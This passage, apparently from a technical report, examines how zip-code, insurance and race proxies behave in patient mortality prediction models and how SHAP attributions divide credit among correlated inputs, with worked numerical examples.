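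The choice of index matters too. Limburg and colleagues tested two versions of the area deprivation index. The version distributed by the University of Wisconsin did not predict high blood pressure in small towns and rural areas. That version combines its inputs without putting them on a common scale, so a measure in large units, such as home value in dollars, can outweigh a measure in percentages. The original version standardizes its inputs and worked better there. The two versions predicted death about equally well. Switching between tracts and block groups made little difference.

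### Park access and deaths from sepsis

The **ecological fallacy** is the mistake of concluding that individuals follow a pattern seen in areas. *Social Determinants of Sepsis Mortality in the United States* (Khaleghi Ardabili, Vafaei Sadr and colleagues, 2024) is an unusually hard case. The study used records of 4.4 million US patients with sepsis. For privacy reasons, the records included only the first three digits of each zip code, and only 77.9% of patients had a valid one. The researchers calculated the death rate in each three-digit area, split the areas at the median, and trained a random forest to predict which half an area belonged to.

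The model was correct about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its most important input was park access, the percentage of people who live within half a mile or a mile of a park. Median park access was 64% in areas with low mortality and 28% in areas with high mortality.

The researchers suggest that more green space could reduce mortality, but this finding doesn't show that parks prevent deaths from sepsis. The model did not predict whether any patient would die. The researchers converted county figures for park access to three-digit zip areas, so the data don't show how far each patient lived from a park. The data also lacked detailed clinical information about the patients.

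Park access may instead have ranked first because it separates cities from the countryside, where people with sepsis may be older, live farther from intensive care or have lost their local hospital. The low-mortality areas do sound like cities. Compared with the high-mortality areas, they had more crowded homes, more households struggling with housing costs and more residents from racial and ethnic minorities. Fewer of their residents were over 65, and fewer households lacked broadband.

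Overlap between the variables makes the ranking even harder to interpret. When the researchers put several variables into a regression together, the coefficient for park access shrank from −1.13 to −0.58. They left out income, poverty and the area deprivation index because these overlapped too much with other variables, so the park access coefficient may still partly reflect them. The journal version, *Social Determinants of Sepsis Mortality in the United States* (2025), calls park access a possible proxy for broader neighborhood resources. The zip code stands in for the county's parks, which stand in for those resources, which stand in for the conditions in which a particular patient lived.

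Areas with more minority residents had lower mortality, but inferring from this that minority patients with sepsis are less likely to die would be an ecological fallacy. The invented figures below show how they could be more likely to die.

| Area | Minority patients | Death rate, minority | Death rate, white | Death rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 10% | 40% | 36% | 36.4% |
| City | 30% | 32% | 28% | 29.2% |

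The area with more minority patients has the lower death rate, but within each area minority patients die more often. Khaleghi Ardabili and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to individuals, but a hospital that added park access to a patient's sepsis score would be assuming that they do.

### What insurance class tells a model

A payer code reflects the rules of each insurance program as well as the patient's circumstances. Medicare coverage gives a model almost no information about a 70-year-old, since nearly everyone that age has it, but a 45-year-old with Medicare usually has a disability or kidney failure. A logistic regression with a single weight for Medicare averages the two cases unless the developers add a term that lets the weight vary with age.

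Medicaid coverage is a sign of low income, but eligibility rules vary by state, so someone on Medicaid in one state might be uninsured with the same income in another. Many poor older people have both Medicare and Medicaid. Medicare normally pays first, so a field with room for only one payer will show Medicare and omit the Medicaid coverage that indicates low income.

An insurance class of "none" may mean that a patient put off going to the hospital because of the cost and arrived sicker. It can also mean that nobody has found the insurance card yet, or that an application for coverage is still in progress. The meaning of "none" therefore depends partly on when the hospital records the payer.

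Suppose 1,000 patients arrive without insurance and 40 die on the first day. Hospital staff then help half of the remaining 960 enroll in Medicaid. Another 48 patients die later, 24 with Medicaid and 24 without. If the record keeps only the final payer, it shows 24 deaths among 480 Medicaid patients (5%) and 64 deaths among 520 uninsured patients (12%).

| Final payer | Patients | Died | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
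| None | 520 | 64 | 12.3% |
| Medicaid | 480 | 24 | 5.0% |

All of these patients arrived uninsured, and enrolling didn't save anyone in this example. Those who died on the first day never had time to enroll. A model trained on the final payer would associate being uninsured with more than double the risk of death, and would apply that association to new patients on arrival, before they could enroll. Using the payer recorded at the time of prediction avoids this problem, if the hospital has kept that record.

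Some datasets rarely update a patient's insurance class. In *The prediction of all-cause mortality in end-stage kidney disease patients*, Smith, Donelan and colleagues (2026) used a national registry of people with kidney failure. The registry updates insurance and employment only when there is an event to report, such as a transplant or a death. They used each patient's insurance in 2015 to predict death by August 2021. Many patients must have changed insurance in between, yet insurance type was among the strongest predictors, along with other illnesses, age, employment, the disease that caused the kidney failure and body mass index.

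How researchers group payers can also change what the insurance field means. The Florida study of COVID-19 put Medicare and private insurance in one category, and Medicaid and no insurance in another. The first category mixes retired people with people in work. The second included 8.9% of white patients and 19.4% of Black patients, so the field also carries some information about race. Insurance was unknown for 3.3% of white patients and 4.5% of Black patients. The Florida researchers filled in missing values from the most similar patients, whereas Smith and colleagues removed patients whose insurance was missing. Filling in values keeps more patients but can give someone the wrong payer, while removing patients can leave out people who died before anyone asked about their insurance.

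Insurance status in Florida also had a moderately high correlation with air pollution. A model without pollution data could attribute some of the effect of pollution to insurance, and a hospital might then expect better coverage to prevent deaths caused by pollution.

Area-level insurance data can also mislead. In *Impact of social determinants of health on improving the LACE index* (2022), a model predicted fewer readmissions for patients from areas with more uninsured adults. People without insurance may avoid the hospital because they fear the bill, so the lower rate may reflect poor access rather than better health. A model that predicts death would not have this problem, as long as its data include deaths outside the hospital.

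### Whether race and zip codes improve predictions of death

The largest study in favor of adding neighborhood data is of heart failure patients. Matthew Segar, Ambarish Pandey and colleagues trained random forests to predict death in the hospital, using data from 123,634 patients admitted from 2010 to 2020, MDedge reports. Separate models for Black patients and everyone else performed identically to a single model that ignored race.

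Both new models did much better than the older heart failure score. The AUROC was 0.81 for Black patients and 0.82 for others in held-out data, compared with 0.69 for the older score in both groups. In a larger set of 553,506 patients, whose records had more gaps, the AUROC fell to 0.74 and 0.75. The new models also used more flexible methods than the older score, so the improvement can't all be due to how they handled race. A model without the race field may still use information about race, because other inputs can reveal it.

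Segar and colleagues then added zip code data on income, education, unemployment and other conditions. They reported the effect as a **net reclassification improvement**, which measures whether a new model moves patients' predicted risks in the right direction. For patients who died, it takes the fraction whose risk went up minus the fraction whose risk went down. For survivors, it takes the fraction whose risk went down minus the fraction whose risk went up. The measure is the sum of these two differences, so it would be 2 if risk went up for every patient who died and down for every survivor.

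The improvement was 0.22 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.30), and there was no clear improvement for other patients. A value of 0.22 could mean that a net 10% of the patients who died moved up in predicted risk and a net 12% of survivors moved down. It doesn't mean that the model classified 22% more patients correctly.

Five zip code variables were among the 20 best predictors for Black patients: average income, vacant homes, unemployment, adults without a high school degree and people over 65. Together they accounted for 11.6% of the risk of death in the hospital. For other patients, only the percentage of people over 65 made the top 20, and it accounted for 0.5%. These percentages estimate how much of the risk would disappear if the factors did. The estimates hold only if the factors cause deaths, which is a big assumption for neighborhood data, as the sepsis study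 shows.

Yang and colleagues got a different result in intensive care. They linked MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, to three sources of social data for 42,665 adults who stayed in the hospital for at least three days. They used county averages to protect privacy, and they included only patients with Massachusetts zip codes. Models that used social data alone had AUROCs below 0.60. Adding these data to medical records didn't improve the AUROC for death in the hospital, death within a year or readmission within 30 days.

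Calibration improved somewhat. With one of the three sources, the average gap between predicted and observed risk of death in the hospital fell from 0.11 to 0.03, and the false positive rate fell from 0.09 to 0.04. But the model also missed more deaths.

The researchers then made 27 comparisons within each group of diabetic patients, one for each combination of three outcomes, three types of medical data and three sources of social data. The table shows the number of comparisons in which social data significantly changed calibration.

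| Diabetic patients | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 3 |
| Over 75 | 3 | 0 |
| Women | 1 | 0 |
| Not English-speaking | 3 | 1 |

The evidence that county data help any particular group is weak, even for patients over 75 and patients who don't speak English, whose results look encouraging. For Black diabetic patients, it is slightly unfavorable. Of the 135 comparisons, 15 were significant at the 5% level, and 6 of those were in the wrong direction. About 7 would be significant by chance even if social data had no effect.

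More recent studies have mostly found small gains or none. The table gives AUROCs, or the closely related C statistic, before and after researchers added social data.

| Patients and outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure, death over about six years | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| Heart valve replacement, death within five years | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Heart failure with preserved pumping, readmission or death within six months | 0.586 | 0.603 |
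| Heart failure with reduced pumping, readmission or death within six months | 0.637 | 0.641 |

The kidney failure figures come from Smith and colleagues, who used data on 108,975 patients and 59 community variables. They found no meaningful gain for any racial, ethnic or regional group either. The heart valve study, *Outcomes After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025), added frailty and social vulnerability together, so some or all of the gain may come from frailty. The largest gain in the table, 0.017, is for heart failure with preserved pumping in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes* (2026). That model also used information about individuals, such as money problems mentioned in doctors' notes, and its outcome included readmission, which depends more on access to care than death does. The model for reduced pumping used the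 same kinds of information and gained only 0.004. In two pediatric intensive care units, adding a neighborhood index did not significantly improve predictions for children with suspected infections (*Association of the child opportunity index with in-hospital mortality*, 2025).

Smith and colleagues also tested adding race and ethnicity, which raised their best model's AUROC slightly, from 0.787 to 0.795. In the heart failure registry there was no gain. The kidney registry has few repeated laboratory measurements, so race may have been a proxy for more unmeasured information there.

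### Why the studies disagree

How much a proxy variable adds depends on what other data the model has. The kidney registry records each patient's own insurance and employment, so a zip code's unemployment rate adds less. In intensive care, blood tests and vital signs show how sick a patient is now, whatever the reason. A patient who delayed care because of poverty may arrive with failing kidneys, and the model can use the kidney results even if it has no data on the patient's poverty.

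Timing may matter for a similar reason. In *Influence of social deprivation index on in-hospital outcomes of COVID-19*, which covered more than 30,000 patients in New York City hospitals, adding a neighborhood index barely changed the AUROC for death (0.80 without it and 0.81 with it). The same group had earlier found that the index was associated with being hospitalized for COVID-19. Neighborhood conditions may affect who gets sick enough to need a hospital more than they affect who dies there. That can't be the whole explanation, because the heart failure registry also covered deaths in the hospital, and the kidney study followed patients for years without finding a gain.

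Coarse data are another likely reason. One of Yang and colleagues' sources had only 56 distinct sets of values across all their patients. A variable that hardly varies can't separate patients who die from those who survive. Foryciarz and colleagues also expect social data to help less when everyone in the training data lives in similar conditions. The heart failure registry covered hospitals across the country and used zip codes rather than counties. But Yang and colleagues also found no improvement in a dataset with patients from 49 states, although there they were predicting readmission and had only three-digit zip codes.

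Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay the same while patients' predicted risks change a lot. Net reclassification counts those changes, but it can be positive for a useless variable if the new model is badly calibrated. Segar and colleagues also found better discrimination in Black patients, which makes their result more convincing than the net reclassification of 0.22 would be alone.

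Data about individuals would probably improve predictions more than data about areas. Yang and colleagues report that earlier studies using individual social data generally found better predictions, and Limburg and colleagues' results on education and poverty suggest the same is true for predicting death. But hospitals rarely have such data. Even in the 49-state dataset, which comes from a research program that surveys its volunteers about their living conditions, fewer than 15% of participants had completed that survey, each only once.

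## How SHAP divides credit among related variables

Adding social data often barely changes a model's accuracy, but a doctor can't infer from that how much one patient's score depended on zip code or insurance class. To find out, many researchers use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP splits a prediction among the model's inputs, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The split is fairly easy to interpret when the inputs are unrelated. But race, zip code and insurance class are related to each other and to many other fields in the record, so the split depends on technical choices that most readers never see.

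### One patient's values by hand

Suppose a model has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the patient is over 75, has low blood pressure and has no insurance. Each is true of half the hospital's patients, independently of the others. The predicted risk starts at 4%. The model adds 6 percentage points for age, 10 for low blood pressure, and another 8 if a patient has both low blood pressure and no insurance. (These numbers are invented.) A patient with all three has a predicted risk of 28%, and the average over all patients is 14%. SHAP divides the 14-point difference among the three inputs.

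To do that, it needs the model's average prediction for someone who knows only part of the patient's record.

| Known inputs | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Age | 17% |
| Blood pressure | 21% |
| Insurance | 16% |
| Age and blood pressure | 24% |
| Age and insurance | 19% |
| Blood pressure and insurance | 25% |
| All three | 28% |

Learning that the patient has no insurance raises the average by 2 points if the blood pressure is still unknown (from 14% to 16%, or from 17% to 19%) and by 4 points if it is already known. Since the order matters, Shapley's rule averages over all six orders in which someone could learn the three facts. Insurance comes before blood pressure in half of them, so the SHAP value for insurance is 3 points. The same calculation gives 3 points to age and 8 to blood pressure, for a total of 14.

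The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the SHAP value of input i, n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in that set. v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in that average when i is also known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. Σ means adding the results for every possible S. For insurance, the sets are no inputs, age alone, blood pressure alone, and both, with fractions of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The sum is 2/3 + 2/6 + 4/6 + 4/3, or 3 points.

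Editing the payer field changes the prediction by more than these 3 points. If a clerk finds the patient's insurance card and corrects the record, the predicted risk falls from 28% to 20%, a drop of 8 points. The SHAP value of insurance goes from 3 to −3, which accounts for 6 of them. The other 2 come from blood pressure, whose SHAP value falls from 8 to 6 although the blood pressure itself is the same. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that a plot of one input's SHAP values may not show how the prediction changes with that input, because the other inputs' SHAP values can change at the same time.

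### The baseline and the scale

SHAP values are additive, meaning that the baseline plus all of a patient's SHAP values equals the model's prediction for that patient. The baseline is the model's average prediction over a set of background patients, so each SHAP value is a comparison with those patients.

A payer code's SHAP value can depend heavily on the choice of background patients. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the background average. In the earlier logistic regression, having no insurance added 0.25 to the log-odds of death. If 8% of the background patients have no insurance, an uninsured patient gets a SHAP value of 0.23 and an insured patient gets −0.02. If the background comes from a hospital where 60% have no insurance, the values are 0.10 and −0.15.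 If all the background patients are uninsured, an uninsured patient gets 0, although the weight is still 0.25.

The units of SHAP values also depend on the model. According to the SHAP documentation, values for models built with XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, are in log-odds by default, while values for scikit-learn random forests are in probabilities. The extra 0.25 in log-odds that raised a 4.1% risk to 5.2% would raise a 50% risk to 56%, so a log-odds SHAP value has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. To get a probability, an analyst has to add the baseline and all the SHAP values, then convert the total.

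The baseline can also differ from the average risk after it is converted from log-odds to a probability. Two patients with risks of 1% and 50% have an average risk of 25.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting the result gives 9.1%.

### How to read a summary plot

Most papers show SHAP values in a summary plot, also called a beeswarm plot. Each row is an input, and each dot in it is a patient. A dot to the right of zero means the input raised that patient's predicted risk. The color shows the value of the input, so if the dots for uninsured patients are all on the right, the model associates having no insurance with a higher risk. Dots of one color spread out sideways if the input's SHAP value also depends on other inputs.

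According to the page on SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the plot orders its rows by mean absolute SHAP value by default, which emphasizes broad average effects over rare but large ones. This can push a small insurance group far down the plot. In a linear model, a payer class that covers 2% of patients and has a weight of 0.5 gets a mean absolute value of 0.02. A field that is true of half the patients and has a weight of only 0.1 gets 0.05, so it ranks higher.

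### What to use in place of an unknown input

The table of average predictions assumed that a model can predict from part of a record. Most models can't, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other patients. There are two main ways to do this.

**Interventional SHAP** draws the missing values from all the background patients, whatever the known inputs are. If it knows only that a patient has Medicare, it fills in ages from everyone in the data, including children. **Conditional SHAP**, also called observational SHAP, draws them only from patients who match the known inputs, so it would use the ages of people on Medicare. In symbols:

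- interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, x_S is the patient's known values, X is the record of a random background patient, and X_rest is the background patient's values for the unknown inputs. E means the average. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods generally give different values unless the inputs are independent, as they were in the example with three inputs.

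Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so they approximated them by assuming that the inputs are independent, which in practice gives interventional values. The current software for tree models uses the interventional method if the user supplies background data. Otherwise it uses the number of training patients who went down each branch of the trees. Two analysts can therefore get different SHAP values from the same model if only one of them supplies the optional background data.

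### Two models with the same predictions

Suppose a zip flag, Z, is 1 for patients from poor zip codes, and a payer flag, P, is 1 for patients on Medicaid. In this hospital's data the two flags always agree, and each is 1 for half the patients. Developers train two models:

- Model 1: risk = 0.10 + 0.06Z
- Model 2: risk = 0.10 + 0.03Z + 0.03P

Both models predict 16% for patients with both flags and 10% for everyone else, so comparing their predictions would not distinguish them. The baseline is 13%, so SHAP has 3 percentage points to divide for a patient with both flags.

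| | Model 1, interventional | Model 2, interventional | Either model, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, nothing known | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Average, Z known | 0.16 | 0.145 | 0.16 |
| Average, P known | 0.13 | 0.145 | 0.16 |
| Average, both known | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| **SHAP value of Z** | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| **SHAP value of P** | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The interventional values show which fields each formula uses. The conditional values are the same for both models because the two flags carry the same information. In model 1, the conditional values assign half the credit to the payer flag, which isn't in the formula.

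Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use nearly the same example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue that conditional SHAP is a mistake. With conditional values, an input can get credit even though changing it would never change the model's output. They recommend the interventional method and warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

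But interventional SHAP has to run the model on combinations of features that no patient in the data has. To get the 0.145 in the table, it scored patients from poor zip codes who aren't on Medicaid. That did no harm here because the formulas are simple, but a more flexible model could predict almost anything for such patients. Suppose model 3 predicts 16% for patients with both flags, 10% for those with neither or with only the payer flag, and 90% for those with only the zip flag. Its predictions for real patients are identical to those of models 1 and 2. Yet for a patient with both flags, interventional SHAP gives the zip code 21.5 points and the payer −18.5 points. A doctor who saw those values might think that the patient's neighborhood greatly raised the risk of death and that Medicaid offset most of it, when the prediction is only 3 points above average. Conditional SHAP would still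 give each flag 1.5 points.

### The dispute over which method is right

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between interventional and conditional values a "catch-22". Interventional values depend on how a model behaves on unfamiliar combinations of inputs. Conditional values require working out how all the inputs are related, and the number of sets of known inputs doubles with each new input. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data. If only three patients share someone's age, zip code and payer, the conditional average depends on those three.

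Some of their criticisms apply to both methods. If a model multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same share of the prediction, even if one has an extreme value. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Kumar and colleagues conclude that SHAP is a poor general-purpose measure of importance and should be used only for narrow purposes where its meaning is clear.

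The main reply is that the right method depends on the question. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), who include both of SHAP's inventors, recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the data. They tested this advice in two ways.

The first test used a model of loan defaults. The researchers set each applicant's inputs to the average one at a time, in order of SHAP value. Predicted risk fell much faster when they ordered the inputs by interventional values. This is close to what the definitions imply, because changing an input that the model doesn't use can't change its output. In the other test, they used real gene measurements from leukemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They found more of the 40 genes with conditional values, because the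 model tended to use only one gene from each correlated group. But they could get similar results with interventional values by using another type of regression, which spreads its weights over correlated inputs, so part of the problem was the model rather than SHAP.

The disagreement continues. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and looks for better ways to estimate it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides a method for calculating confidence intervals with established guarantees, which existing software for ranking inputs by conditional importance did not give. Without them, a reader couldn't tell whether zip code really ranked above insurance or was only ahead by chance.

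Sarpong and Commey think there is usually no single correct method, because each starts from different assumptions. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods, some not based on Shapley's rule, on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ranking. They propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report their assumptions along with their results.

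### How other columns change a proxy's rank

Suppose models 1 and 2 also include a blood test with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.02. With interventional values, zip code ranks above the blood test in model 1 (0.03), but in model 2 zip code and payer both rank below it (0.015 each). A paper about model 1 might report that zip code was the most important predictor, and a paper about model 2 that social factors mattered less than the blood test, even though the models make the same predictions for every patient. A proxy's rank therefore depends partly on which correlated columns the developers included and how training happened to divide the weight among them.

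Kumar and colleagues show that counting a duplicate column as an input can change the conditional values of all the other inputs. If a zip flag that always matches the insurance field is added to the model with age, blood pressure and insurance, the predictions stay the same. But insurance and the zip flag now get about 1.3 points each, or 2.7 together, instead of the 3 points that insurance had alone, and blood pressure goes up from 8 to 8.3. If one of two identical columns were a protected attribute, two fairness auditors of the same model could report different figures for it, depending on whether they counted the other column.

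One column can also determine another without being a copy of it. If a patient's deprivation score is looked up by zip code, the zip code determines the score, but several zip codes can share one score. *RelShap* (2026) proposes a way to account for such relationships. In its example, a linear model with two inputs, half of the second input's credit moves to the input that determines it. If the usual interventional method gives a patient's deprivation score 2 points in such a model, RelShap moves 1 of them to the zip code.

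### Adding up the columns for a zip code

Most models can't use a category such as "Medicaid" directly, so developers often split each field into yes-or-no columns, one for each category. Shi, Rahman and colleagues (2023), for example, use four columns for payer and three for race in *Using Explainable AI to Cross-Validate Socio-economic Disparities Among Covid-19 Patient Mortality*, and they rank each column separately. Splitting a field can make it look unimportant, especially if it has many categories.

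A model might represent 100 zip codes as 100 columns, each marking 1% of the patients. If it adds 3 points to the risk in half of the zip codes and subtracts 3 points in the other half, zip code moves every patient's prediction by 3 points. But each column is zero for 99% of patients, so its mean absolute SHAP value is only about 0.06 points. In a summary plot, all 100 columns could rank below an input that moves predictions by a tenth of a point.

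The solution is to add up each patient's SHAP values for all the zip code columns before taking absolute values and averaging over patients. This gives the correct figure of 3 points. Adding up the 100 column averages instead gives 5.9 points, because positive and negative values for the same patient no longer cancel. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) adds up the race columns in the same way.

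An analyst can also treat all the columns as a single input from the start. *groupShapley* (2021) proves that under certain conditions, but not in general, this gives the same result as adding up the separate values. In the example with a duplicate of the insurance field, the two columns get 3 points as a group, but their separate values add up to only 2.7. Grouping has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on how many copies of the same information are in the group. It can't show how much credit belongs to each field, but there may be no good way to divide the credit when two fields always agree.

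SHAP values also depend on how developers define the categories. Hwang and colleagues trained models on 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. When the researchers kept one racial category and merged all the others, the average SHAP value of race fell, whichever category they kept. Replacing exact ages with age ranges moved age by as many as 20 places in some people's feature rankings. Part of the change reflected real differences between the models, because the researchers retrained the model each time and coarser categories gave it less information to use. But a low value for race in such a model may only mean that the categories were too broad. The same could happen to insurance in the intensive care data that group privately insured and uninsured patients under "Other".

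### What a small value can hide

A model can have the information in an input even when that input's SHAP value is zero. In model 1, the payer flag gets an interventional value of zero, yet anyone who knows the zip flag also knows the payer. If race is not an input, it normally doesn't appear in the SHAP plot, even if the model picks up information about race from other inputs, as Liao and Voldman's intensive care networks did.

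Conditional SHAP can give credit to a variable that the model never received. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in a national health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero. When they included it in the conditional calculation, it received credit because it is correlated with the inputs, and the other variables received relatively less. The researchers suggest that the same method could reveal whether a model depends indirectly on a protected attribute that its developers removed, but they admit a simple check of correlations could do this too. Credit for race would show only that race is associated with the inputs behind the prediction, not that the model infers each patient's race.

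An input can even get zero credit when it completely determines a patient's prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give several examples in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. In one, adapted here to patients, a model predicts a 12% risk of death for everyone on Medicare. For other patients, it predicts 13% in zip A and 9% in zip B. Half the patients have Medicare, half live in each zip code, and insurance and zip code are independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP agree.

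The baseline is 11.5%, and the model predicts 12% for a Medicare patient from zip A. If we learn the patient's insurance first, the average prediction rises from 11.5% to 12%. If we learn it after the zip code, the average falls from 12.5% to 12%. SHAP averages these two changes, which cancel, so Medicare gets a value of zero and the zip code gets the full half-point increase over the baseline. But changing this patient's zip code would leave the prediction at 12%, and only changing the insurance could alter it.

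*InstaSHAP* (2025) argues in response that researchers should judge an input's overall importance by whether its SHAP value varies across patients, not by its value for one patient. The value varies in this example, because Medicare gets a full point for a Medicare patient from zip B. That answers the criticism for a summary plot of the whole hospital, but it doesn't help a doctor reading the explanation for the patient from zip A. For individual explanations, Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the average prediction in Shapley's formula with a measure based on whether the known inputs are enough to guarantee the prediction.

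### Why SHAP values are not causal effects

SHAP explains a model's predictions, which can be good even when they rely on variables that have no effect on the outcome. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, Scott Lundberg (a co-inventor of SHAP) and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they know the true effect of every variable. Advertising has no effect on renewals, but it appears to increase them in the model because the company spends more on people who use the product a lot. Discounts slightly increase renewals, but they appear to reduce them in the model because the sales staff give the largest discounts to the customers who are most likely to leave.

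The same reversal could occur with insurance. If hospital staff put the most effort into enrolling very sick patients in Medicaid, Medicaid could raise the predicted risk of death in a model without good measures of illness, even if the coverage saves lives. The positive SHAP value would correctly describe the model's prediction, but it would not show that Medicaid causes deaths.

Dillon and colleagues recommend causal methods for causal questions. Their data include everything that influences advertising, so they could adjust for those influences. When they did, they found no evidence that advertising affects renewals. They could not estimate the effect of discounts this way, because their data don't include how much each customer needed the product. Hospitals have a similar problem with zip codes if they don't record income or delays in care.

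Janzing and colleagues describe interventional SHAP as causal, but they mean the effect of a model's inputs on its output. In that sense, changing the zip code in model 1 causes the prediction to change. This does not show whether moving to another zip code would change the patient's risk of death.

Several newer methods try to account for real-world causes. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) averages only over orders that fit what researchers believe about causes. If they believe zip code affects insurance, zip code always comes first, and in the example with two flags it gets all 3 points in both models. If they instead believe insurance affects where people live, the payer gets all 3 points, even in model 1, which doesn't use it. The data can't show which belief is right, because the two flags always have the same value. Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior beliefs a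 significant limitation.

The choice of method can change the results greatly. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) compares three methods on the same simulated data, measuring how much of the variation in the outcome each input explains.

| Method | D | G | C₁ | C₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Conditional | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
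| Asymmetric | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

Input D is six times as important as G by the first method and about half as important as G by the last. C₁ gets the same share with every method. The total doesn't change either, so a reader couldn't tell which method the researchers used by checking that the values add up correctly.

Ordinary Shapley values divide credit among all the inputs in a chain of causes, including those that affect the outcome only through other inputs. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which one input affects a second, which affects a third, which affects the outcome, much like the path from race to insurance to treatment to death. Once the third input is known, the first doesn't help predict the outcome. But if each step adds the same amount of random noise, the first input still gets 11% of the explained variation, compared with 28% for the second and 61%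 for the third. The 11% understates the first input's whole effect, because much of the credit for that effect goes to the later inputs, and overstates its direct effect, which is zero.

*Null importance* (2026) describes causal Shapley values, which go further than changing the order. They replace the conditional averages with predictions of what would happen to the unknown inputs if someone changed the known ones. An input with no causal effect on the prediction then gets zero, but an input with an effect can also get zero, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. The calculation requires a causal model of how race, neighborhood, insurance and illness affect one another. Race combines several causes, so it is hard even to say what changing it would mean.

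## What SHAP has shown in models of patient death

Several studies have applied SHAP to models that predict patient death from inputs that include payer, race or place. These variables sometimes rank above recognized measures of illness. Explaining why usually requires facts that a SHAP plot leaves out, such as who was in the data and how long researchers followed them.

### Medicare, Medicaid and age

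Shi and colleagues studied COVID-19 patients at five hospitals in the Austin area from March 2020 to December 2021. They trained and tested an XGBoost model on 18,368 hospital visits with complete data, 601 of them by patients who died. The ten inputs included age, gender, race, insurance class and a shortened zip code, but no diagnoses, vital signs or blood tests.

The type of visit (inpatient, outpatient or emergency) mattered most in the SHAP results. Older age, male gender and Medicare, which ranked sixth, raised the predicted risk. Medicaid lowered it slightly, and race had little effect. Zip code had a moderate effect on average, but it was one of the two largest contributors to the prediction for one patient who died.

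The model itself was weak at finding deaths. The researchers report a recall of 0.97, but this is an average over all patients, nearly all of whom survived. Of the 118 deaths in the test data, the model identified only 3 or 4. Predicting survival for everyone would have been correct just as often. (The model may still have ranked patients usefully.)

Shi and colleagues also compared SHAP with LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. For the average patient, the two methods agreed on the direction of effect for 85% of the inputs. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanations are reliable, but two methods can also agree about a model that misses most deaths.

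They suggest that Medicare raised the predicted risk because people on Medicare are older. That is probably most of the explanation, but age was already an input. A decision tree can often get nearly the same result by splitting patients on Medicare as by splitting them at age 65, so SHAP may have attributed some of age's effect to Medicare. But the patient who died in their example was 64, a year too young to qualify for Medicare by age, and Medicare still raised the predicted risk. The payer field may have reflected a disability or kidney failure, or the model may have applied what it learned from older Medicare patients.

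Comparing patients of similar ages would help to separate these explanations. The numbers below are invented.

| Patients | Number | Died | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, Medicare | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Under 65, other payers | 7,500 | 75 | 1% |
| 65 or over, Medicare | 1,900 | 133 | 7% |
| 65 or over, other payers | 100 | 7 | 7% |

Overall, 6.4% of the Medicare patients died, compared with 1.1% of the others, a gap of 5.3 percentage points. If Medicare patients had died at the same rate as other patients in their age group, 138 would have died instead of 153, so age accounts for 4.7 points of the gap. The other 0.6 points come entirely from patients under 65, whose Medicare coverage is a sign of serious illness. Shi and colleagues leave the analysis of correlated inputs to future work, so the share due to age in Austin is unknown.

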